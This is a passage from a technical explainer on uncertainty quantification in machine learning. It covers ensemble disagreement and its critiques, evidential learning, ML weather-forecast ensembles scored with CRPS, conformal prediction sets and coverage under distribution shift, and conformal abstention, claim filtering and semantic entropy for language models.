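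For the coin with eight heads in ten tosses, the posterior peaks at a bias of 0.8, where the curvature is $8/0.8^2 + 2/0.2^2 = 62.5$. The bell curve's standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{62.5} = 0.126$, close to the exact 0.120. But the curve is centred at 0.8 instead of the exact mean of 0.75, and about 6% of its area lies on impossible biases above 1. A network with a million weights would need a table of curvatures with a trillion entries, so many applications apply the method only to the network's last layer.

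| Method | Training cost | Cost per prediction | What differs between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | $M$ networks | $M$ runs | Starting weights |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network | $M$ runs | Units switched off |
| Laplace, last layer | One network and its curvature | One run, plus $M$ runs of the last layer | Weights near one solution |

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) that the computation needed for training usually limits deep ensembles to five to ten members. An ensemble this small can easily miss an unusual but plausible model.

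### Splitting the uncertainty in two

If $H$ is the entropy, $p_m$ is the prediction of member $m$ and $\bar p$ is the average of all the predictions, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_{\text{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The last term is the members' average KL divergence from the mean prediction. It equals the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member, which is how much uncertainty about the answer would fall, on average, if we learned which member was right.

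The four ensembles below all give "yes" an average probability of 0.5, so each has a total entropy of 1 bit.

| Members' probability of "yes" | Average entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Many researchers interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Under this interpretation, when all members give 0.5, the outcome is as random as a fair coin flip, and more data would not help. A split between 0 and 1 would also mean that the question has a definite answer, which a single label would reveal.

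Wimmer and colleagues object to the result for the evenly spread ensemble. An even spread is the standard way to represent complete ignorance, so they expect it to have the highest possible epistemic uncertainty, but the formula classes 0.72 of the 1 bit as aleatoric. The ensemble split between 0 and 1 has the maximum disagreement, even though it contains more knowledge, because it has ruled out every value in between. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models better than it measures ignorance. Conflict may still be the right thing to measure when choosing which labels to buy, because one label resolves it.

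They also object that the measure changes when the members' probabilities shift without spreading out. They report a disagreement of 0.04 bits for members spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.08 for members spread from 0.45 to 0.85. The second figure should be about 0.043, so the effect is real but small. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, attribute the effect to log loss, which penalises differences more heavily near 0 and 1. With squared error, disagreement becomes the variance of the members' probabilities, which is 0.013 for both ranges. Using variance does not resolve the objection about ignorance, because the variance is 0.25 for the ensemble split between 0 and 1 and only 0.083 for the one spread evenly from 0 to 1.

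### How well the two estimates separate in practice

If an ensemble correctly separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, more training images should reduce only its epistemic estimate, because the images themselves get no clearer. Wimmer and colleagues found that the aleatoric estimate also started high and fell as they added images in three of four tests. They then took networks trained on rectangles and showed them irregular polygons, which should have raised epistemic uncertainty. With a Laplace approximation, nearly all of the increase was epistemic, while with a deep ensemble both estimates rose.

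Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran a larger test with 12 methods that produce a spread of predictions. For each method, they ranked ImageNet photographs by the aleatoric estimate and again by the epistemic estimate. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. When the correlation is near 1, the two estimates put the photographs in nearly the same order, so the second adds almost no information.

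Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet, so a network learns less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier and the estimate from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a photograph's internal representation lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis method was the best at detecting distorted photographs, but it was the only one tuned on distortions of that strength, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of strength. Two separate tools may therefore do better than one formula, though this pair is not yet a general solution.

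### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning trains one network to output a distribution over probabilities, to avoid the computation that many models require. For a yes-or-no question, the network outputs two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. The predicted probability of "yes" is $a/(a+b)$, and the total $a+b$ acts as the number of observations behind that prediction. Outputs of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict 0.5, but the first gives a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, while the second gives a narrow one with a standard deviation of 0.05.

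The training labels say only "yes" or "no", and both outputs give each label a probability of 0.5. A loss based on that probability is therefore the same for both, so other parts of the training have to determine the total. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, conclude that the resulting epistemic estimates are relative, not absolute. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, similarly call the version for numerical predictions a heuristic. Another critique, *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), reports errors in the proofs of an influential earlier one.

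Heuristic uncertainty estimates can still be useful. In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, two evidential methods were the best at assigning higher uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones. However, the classifiers that used these methods were less accurate, which cancelled the advantage when the system could abstain.

### The dispute over the two categories

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes replacing the two categories with quantities based on a decision. It defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, calculated with the model's own probabilities. This is the variance for squared error and the entropy for log loss. The reducible part is the amount by which new data would lower that expected loss.

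By this definition, disagreement between current models only estimates the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the estimate can be poor. Before any tosses, the evenly spread ensemble has 0.28 bits of disagreement about a coin. If the coin turns out to be fair, the uncertainty about each toss stays at 1 bit, so the true reduction is zero. If it lands heads 90% of the time, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, a reduction of 0.53 bits.

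*Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a third category for uncertainty about the domain, meaning whether the process that generates the data has changed. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment*, argue that two categories are too few for language models in conversation. The earlier question about the capital of "this country" illustrates this, since its uncertainty counts as aleatoric but disappears after one follow-up question.

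Sale and colleagues defended the distinction in 2026. According to Alamri and colleagues' summary, they replied that the boundary can depend on what the modeller may change without contradiction, as long as the set-up is stated. On this view, the critics have found faults in particular formulas, not in the distinction.

Alamri and colleagues showed why the set-up matters by training networks to separate two classes with a curved boundary. Networks with one or two hidden units remained more uncertain than the true probabilities justified, even with 20,000 training examples. This excess looked like noise in the data because more data did not reduce it, but wider networks removed it. The defence therefore preserves the concept, but it doesn't help a user whose software reports an "epistemic" number without specifying what could reduce it.

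### When every member has the same blind spot

An ensemble measures only the differences between its members, so it misses any gap in knowledge that they all handle in the same way. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simple example with two input regions and a hidden switch that is equally likely to be on or off. In region 0, labels are fair coin tosses whether the switch is on or off. In region 1, the label is "yes" 90% of the time if the switch is on and 10% if it is off. All the data come from region 0, so they contain no information about the switch. For an input in region 1, half the members of a correct Bayesian ensemble would give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, a disagreement of 0.53 bits.

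Young trained ensembles of eight small networks across many versions of this problem. Every network learned to predict 0.5 for region 1, because that prediction gives the lowest average loss. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end (0.00035 nats, Young's unit), although the true epistemic uncertainty never changed. A single label from region 1 would still move the probability that the switch is on from 50% to either 90% or 10%. Calibration tests would not expose this failure, because "yes" is correct in half of all versions.

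Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. A company that collected more of its usual data to reduce the second part would waste its money. The example is an extreme case because none of the data come from region 1. If a small share did, collecting more would eventually reduce the uncertainty, but the amount of data required is inversely proportional to that share.

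The opposite fault can occur in ordinary deep ensembles, which train on one fixed dataset. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ is 0 for every training item. Training never changes $w_2$, so each member keeps the random value it started with. For a new input with $x_2 = 1$, the members rightly disagree, but the size of the disagreement depends on how widely the developer spread the starting values. Doubling that spread quadruples the variance of the predictions, even though the data are the same. Young proves this for linear models that have more weights than training items. The disagreement can therefore show that an input is unfamiliar, but it doesn't measure how much the model has left to learn about it.

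Members can also agree because they share an error. If every member is a straight line and the true relationship is curved, more data will bring the lines closer together, but they will all still miss the curve. In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue that standard methods then understate epistemic uncertainty and overstate aleatoric uncertainty, because they count the misfit as noise. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 partly synthetic datasets for which they could compute the true uncertainty. Most methods tracked the variance among plausible models more closely than the expected error of the prediction, and so missed the shared error.

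### Ensembles in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters can detect shared errors more easily than most users of machine learning, because they can compare each forecast with the weather that follows. They also have a special reason to use ensembles, because small errors in measurements of the atmosphere grow quickly. They therefore run a model many times from slightly different starting points.

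The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long produced ensemble forecasts with its physics-based system, the IFS. On 1 July 2025, it added AIFS ENS, a machine-learning system that produces 51 forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* describes a single network with 229 million parameters and a resolution of about 30 kilometres. Random noise inside the network makes each forecast different. The forecasts also start from different estimates of the current weather, which come from the IFS, according to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026). ECMWF tunes the size of those starting differences to produce calibrated ensembles.

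Google DeepMind's GenCast also uses one network but generates forecasts by diffusion. It starts with random noise and refines it in steps into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, given the two most recent states. It repeats this process from each new state to extend the forecast, and using different noise produces a different forecast. In each system, all the forecasts come from the same set of weights, so their spread reflects the range of weather that the network predicts could occur. It does not reflect uncertainty about the network itself, which a deep ensemble tries to capture.

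A network that minimises squared error would learn to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, so its members would have no reason to differ. ECMWF instead trains AIFS ENS with a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For forecasts $x_1, \ldots, x_M$ and an observed value $y$, the basic score is

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m |x_m - y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m,n} |x_m - x_n|$$

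Lower scores are better. The first term is the average error, and the second lowers the score as the forecast's spread increases. The CRPS is also the Brier score for the question "will the value be at most $t$?", added up over every threshold $t$.

Suppose three forecasts of wind speed are 10, 12 and 14 metres per second, and the observed speed is 13. Subtracting the credit for spread, 0.89, from the average error, 1.67, gives a CRPS of 0.78. Three identical forecasts of 12 would score 1.00, and forecasts of 0, 12 and 24 would score 3.00. The score therefore penalises both too little spread and too much.

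ECMWF computes the training loss from only two members, and with so few, the basic formula favours members that are too close together. A "fair" version corrects this by replacing $M^2$ with $M(M-1)$, where $M$ is the number of members. But with two members, the fair score is zero whenever the observation falls between them, even if they are 100 metres per second apart. AIFS ENS therefore uses an "almost fair" score, which mixes in a little of the basic score so that a very wide pair is still penalised.

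Forecasters check the spread more directly with the spread-skill ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{spread}}{\text{error}} = \frac{\sqrt{\text{average variance of the members}}}{\sqrt{\text{average squared error of the ensemble mean}}}$$

In a reliable ensemble, the observation behaves like one more member, so the ratio of spread to error should be close to 1. With 50 members, the expected squared error is 2% larger than the variance because the ensemble mean is slightly uncertain. If temperature forecasts have a spread of 1.5 degrees and an error of 2 degrees, the ratio is 0.75 and the ensemble is overconfident. The ratio averages over many forecasts, so it can be 1 even if the ensemble is too wide on calm days and too narrow in storms.

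By 2026, machine-learning ensembles were part of routine weather forecasting. ECMWF put version 2 of AIFS ENS into operation on 12 May 2026 and tentatively scheduled version 3 for the last quarter of the year (ECMWF, 2026). Version 2 predicts more variables, including ocean waves (Clare, Hahner and colleagues, *Implementation of AIFS v2*).

Which ensemble is better depends on what is being forecast. At the launch, ECMWF's *Newsletter #184* (2025) reported that AIFS ENS beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including surface temperature. But *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared 50-member forecasts of wind speed 10 metres above the ground and found the uncorrected IFS substantially better at every forecast length, with a lower CRPS and ranges that contained the observed speed more reliably. Resolution may explain part of the difference, since local wind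 depends on terrain and the IFS grid is about two and a half times finer. The same paper cites a CRPS comparison by the AIFS developers, in which AIFS was better in the tropics and northern mid-latitudes but worse in the southern mid-latitudes.

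## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

An ensemble's spread is a good guide to its errors only if its members don't all make the same mistakes, which is hard for a user to check. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how good the model is. The system returns a set of answers instead of one answer with a probability. The set contains the right answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%, which is called its coverage. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed the method from the late 1990s.

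### Building a prediction set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses labelled cases that the model did not train on. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits an input. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the softmax probability of the answer.
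2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of $n$ held-out cases.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. If $\alpha$ is the error rate the user accepts, the cutoff is the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff.

With 99 held-out photographs and an error rate of 10%, the position is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, each set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.20. A photograph with probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox gets the set {cat, dog}, while one with 0.94 for cat gets {cat}.

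The softmax probabilities need not be calibrated. If the network is often confident in wrong labels, the correct labels of the held-out photographs get high scores, which raises the cutoff and enlarges the sets.

For numerical predictions, the score can be the size of the error. If the 90th smallest of 99 temperature errors is 2.5 degrees, a forecast of 20 degrees becomes the interval from 17.5 to 22.5.

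### Why the coverage holds

The proof relies on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out cases and the new case is equally probable. Independent draws from the same population satisfy this assumption.

Add the new photograph to the 99 held-out ones and rank all 100 by the score of their correct label, assuming no ties. By exchangeability, the new photograph is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Its correct label is in the set exactly when its score is no higher than the 90th smallest held-out score, which happens when its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of that is 90/100. In general, if there are no ties,

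$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{set contains the correct answer}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The proof works for any model and any score, but the guaranteed rate is for including the reference label, even if that label is wrong. With fewer than nine held-out cases, a 10% error rate would put the cutoff beyond the end of the list of held-out scores, so the set would have to include every possible answer.

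The 90% is also an average over possible held-out samples. Long-run coverage varies from one set of 99 cases to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using about 1,000 held-out cases, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

### Valid sets can be useless

The coverage guarantee holds for any score, even an uninformative one. With random scores, a classifier with 1,000 classes would still reach 90% coverage by returning about 900 classes for every photograph. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the score function largely determines whether the sets are useful.

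Coverage alone therefore can't show that a model is good, much as calibration couldn't for the constant rain forecaster. Comparing two models with 90% coverage also requires comparing the size of their sets. A large set at least reveals the model's weakness, which a single label would hide. But a set such as {cat, dog} doesn't show whether the photograph is ambiguous or the network is poorly trained.

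### Coverage on average and coverage for each case

The proof treats the new case as a random draw, so it guarantees marginal coverage, an average over all cases. Suppose temperature errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree on four days in five and 2.9 degrees on the hardest fifth. An interval of 2.33 degrees either side of the forecast has these coverage rates:

| Days | Share of days | Coverage |
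|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 98% |
| Hard | 20% | 58% |
| All | 100% | 90% |

A user who needs the forecast mainly on stormy days would get much less than the advertised 90% coverage. One remedy is to divide each error by an estimate of uncertainty, such as an ensemble's spread, before finding the cutoff. The intervals then widen on days when the ensemble's members disagree. If the spread were exactly right in this example, the intervals would extend 1.64 degrees either side of the forecast on easy days and 4.8 on hard ones, with 90% coverage on both. If the spread is wrong, the overall coverage guarantee still holds, but coverage may again differ between easy and hard days.

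Another remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each group using that group's held-out cases. Like multicalibration, this protects only the groups someone has listed.

Ideally, coverage would hold for every individual input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the doctor's intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, provided they were right often enough for older ones. Conditional coverage rules this out by requiring

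$$P(\text{set contains } Y \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for almost every input $x$, whatever the distribution of the data.

Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can achieve this for numerical predictions. When an exact input, such as a precise combination of continuous measurements, has no chance of recurring, the intervals must have infinite expected length. The data contain no other patient with exactly those measurements, and unless the method assumes that similar patients respond similarly, the outcome could be anything.

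Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to use intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage. These miss at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss fell in one group of 10%, that group would still have 95% coverage. Such intervals are very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without assumptions.

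Coverage can still be guaranteed for a limited collection of groups, such as patients who resemble one another by a chosen measure. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) generalises this guarantee to a chosen class of changes in the mix of inputs.

### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If hard days rise from a fifth to half of all days, the interval of 2.33 degrees covers only $0.5 \times 98\% + 0.5 \times 58\% = 78\%$.

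*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the coverage by weighting each held-out case in proportion to how common its input is in use relative to the held-out data. Hard days get a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ and easy days $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. The cutoff is now the score below which 90% of the weight lies, apart from a small correction for the new case. It rises to about 3.7 degrees, which covers nearly all easy days and 80% of hard ones, or 90% overall.

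This correction makes the coverage less stable. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that weighting reduces the effective number of held-out cases. A common rule of thumb estimates this number by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which gives about 63 for the 99 cases here.

Weighting also requires that the weights be accurate and that the relationship between inputs and answers stay the same. It would not help the photo classifier with the dirty lens, because the held-out set contains no photographs taken through a dirty lens to give more weight to.

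Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop both requirements for forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next prediction. Their method adjusts the error rate $\alpha_t$ used to set the cutoff:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it didn't. With a target $\alpha$ of 10% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so the adjustments cancel out only when one interval in ten misses.

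With these settings, the share of misses after $T$ predictions is within $181/T$ of the target for any sequence of outcomes. This bound is weak after 1,000 predictions, at 18 percentage points, but tightens to 1.8 points after 10,000. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Intervals with a fixed error rate failed badly for Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed near 90% coverage over two-year windows.

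As with Foster and Vohra's calibrated forecaster, a forecaster can meet the long-run guarantee without knowing anything about what it predicts. It could reach 90% coverage by giving an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of every ten and an empty one on the tenth. The adaptive method can also produce infinite intervals after a run of misses, so users need to check the widths as well as the coverage.

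### Abstaining at a controlled error rate

A language model can word an answer in countless ways, so listing a set of possible replies is rarely practical. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) instead used held-out questions to decide when a model should abstain. Google's Gemini Pro gave its most likely answer and ten sampled ones, then estimated how many of the ten agreed with the most likely one. The system abstained if the estimate was below a threshold.

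They chose the lowest threshold at which the number of wrong answers $k$ given to $n$ held-out questions satisfied

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 99 questions and a 10% error rate, the system may give at most nine wrong answers. The guarantee again depends on exchangeability and holds on average over questions.

It also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. The table gives results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. The last column divides the share of wrong answers by the share of questions answered, which gives the error rate among answered questions.

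| Dataset and limit | Score | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Estimated agreement | 33% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 61% | 3.8% | 10% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Estimated agreement | 65% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 54% | 6.2% | 14% |

The system stayed within its 10% limit on TriviaQA, yet about a fifth of the answers it gave using estimated agreement were wrong. A user who sees only those answers could easily misread the guarantee. Using the log-probability of the text as the score nearly doubled the abstentions on the puzzles, which often had long answers. Using a simple count of matching answers made the system abstain on every TriviaQA question at the 10% limit, probably because a count from 0 to 10 allows so few thresholds.

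A program decided which answers were correct. On Temporal Sequences, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculated that the measured error rate could be up to 5 percentage points too low, which is as large as the limit.

Later work controls other quantities. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, give guarantees for the chance that the model answers and the chance that its answer is correct. In their experiments, 75% of the model's answers were correct. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates wrong answers to answerable questions from attempts at questions that have no answer. It requires a reply to pass a confidence threshold and an answerability threshold. The answerability threshold was not enough to control wrong answers. For models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the certified upper limit on the wrong-answer rate was still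 between 31% and 47%.

### Removing doubtful claims

Abstention discards a whole answer even when only one detail is doubtful. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the doubtful details instead. GPT-4 writes an answer, splits it into claims, and scores each claim by how many of five other sampled answers also contain it. People check the claims in a set of held-out answers.

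Suppose a held-out answer has true claims with scores of 5, 4 and 1, and a false one with a score of 2. Its safe threshold is just above 2, which removes the false claim but also the true one scored 1. The method finds the safe threshold for every held-out answer, sorts these thresholds, and takes the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as before. The claims that remain in a new answer are then all true with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

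A filtered answer corresponds to a prediction set because a vaguer statement allows more possibilities. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" allows any birthplace in that state. The table gives Mohri and Hashimoto's approximate results.

| Type of question | Fully correct before | Fully correct after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | Half |
| Search-engine queries | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
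| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

Each type had only 50 questions, which the researchers labelled themselves. They repeatedly split the questions in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. Across these splits, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

Filtering can also remove an expression of doubt. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name and wrote that it could not tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. Its claims were correct, but the reader no longer knew that the question was ambiguous.

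A system can keep more content by weakening the guarantee for difficult questions. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) describes a method that keeps most claims by letting the guaranteed probability vary with the prompt, so one answer might have a 90% guarantee and another 60%.

Claims also depend on one another. A correct step in a proof makes little sense if the filter has removed the step before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore records which claims depend on which, and requires the remaining claims to be logically consistent as well as true. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the actual dependencies may not be available in practice.

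The language model that rewrites the remaining claims as fluent text may also add false ones. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids this risk by calibrating how the model samples its answers instead of filtering them afterwards.

The most thorough test of claim filtering so far is less encouraging than the original results. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, gave models reference documents along with biography, mathematics and search questions. At high target levels, the filter often removed every claim, and the usual measure counts an empty answer as factual. If 40 of 100 answers are empty and 50 of the other 60 are fully correct, the method scores 90%, but only 83% of the non-empty answers are correct.

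The guarantee also failed when the held-out answers came from a different model. When the threshold was set on claims written by GPT-4, the share of fully correct answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. This share also fell sharply when Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the held-out answers as well brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

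## Measuring a language model's uncertainty from its samples and internal states

Conformal methods use a score that ranks reliable answers above unreliable ones to determine whether a language model should abstain or drop a claim. Researchers compute such scores from the model's token probabilities, its repeated answers to the same question, or its internal activations, without needing the model to state how confident it is.

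### Token probabilities

The cheapest score uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway as it writes. Their product shrinks with every token, so a long correct answer can score lower than a short wrong one. The usual correction averages the log-probabilities over the $n$ tokens of the answer:

$$\text{score} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

For the earlier sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the product was 0.36, but this score is 0.95. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, point out that the correction amounts to assuming uncertainty does not depend on length. They say it has had some success in experiments but has little theoretical justification.

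Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a 20-token sentence gives the year a bridge opened, and the model assigns the year a probability of 0.40 and each of the other 19 tokens 0.99. The sentence's score is about 0.95, although the model would give a different year 60% of the time. If it had replied with only the year, the score would have been 0.40.

Neither version solves the earlier problem that different wordings of an answer divide its probability among them.

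### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues deal with wording by measuring the spread over meanings instead of texts. They wanted to detect "confabulations", which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. Their method has four steps:

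1. Sample about ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. A language model judges this, and it needs to compare a new answer with only one member of each group.
3. Estimate the probability of each group $c$, either from the token probabilities of its members or simply from its share of the answers.
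4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$$

Suppose a model is asked which city hosted the 1924 Summer Olympics and gives ten sampled answers, all worded differently. Six mean Paris, three Amsterdam and one Antwerp. The semantic entropy is $-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90$ nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Counting each wording as a separate answer would give $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats. If all ten answers meant Paris, the semantic entropy would be 0, but the entropy over wordings would still be 2.30 nats.

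In the original tests, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the texts. The averages cover five sets of questions on trivia, biology, mathematics and other subjects, and six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. These models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were all much weaker than current ones. Counting answers worked about as well as using token probabilities, so the method can also be used on models whose probabilities are hidden.

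Longer texts need to be split into claims first, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the biographies into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

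Semantic entropy has one value per question, so it is the same whichever answer the user receives. In the Olympics example, it is 0.90 whether the reply is "Antwerp" or "Paris". The share of samples that agree with the reply, 10% for Antwerp and 60% for Paris, is a better guide to confidence in that reply. Liu and colleagues note that this distinction between the question and the reply matters more for generated text than for classification, because the software often draws the reply at random and may pick an unlikely one.

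### Agreement without fixed groups

Sorting answers into groups requires a yes-or-no decision about whether they mean the same thing. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a language model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The exact date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method formed two groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely confabulation.

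Newer measures use degrees of similarity instead. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe a common one, the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. For the year and the date, this similarity is about 0.5. If five answers give the year and five give the date, the average similarity over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself, is 0.75. If five answers say Paris and five say Amsterdam, the average is 0.5. Semantic entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases.

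Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, using models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Two measures built from pairwise similarity, Deg and EigV, did best overall. Deg is based on the average similarity described above. EigV works like a count of distinct meanings, except that two partly similar answers count as less than two. The results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

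Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that use only a model's visible output, on four models and four dataset settings, and found that none was best overall. Methods that made the model compare several candidate answers generally did well, as did methods that combined several signals. Semantic entropy is therefore a useful baseline, but no longer the obvious choice.

### When the samples agree on an error

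Any measure of agreement between samples will miss a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model has learned a common misconception, ten samples may all repeat it, giving a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation and say that their method does not guarantee factual accuracy.

Post-training can make this failure more common. In the earlier example, preference training raised the probability of an answer from 0.6 to 0.92, although the answer was still right only 60% of the time. This raised the chance that all ten samples would give that answer from about 0.6% to about 43%. Ten samples are also too few to reliably reveal a rare alternative. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time has a 35% chance of not appearing in any of them.

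Sampling also takes a lot of computation. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how much several methods need on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy took about 26 times as much computation as having the model judge its own answer. Almost all of that went into generating the samples, and grouping them added only about 6%. The extra computation matters more when a system uses uncertainty estimates as it runs, for instance to decide when to look something up. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) survey this use in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*.

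### Rephrasing the question

Rewording a question can reveal uncertainty that repeating it does not. If a model's answer changes between "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?", the distribution of its answers to either wording alone understates its uncertainty about the fact.

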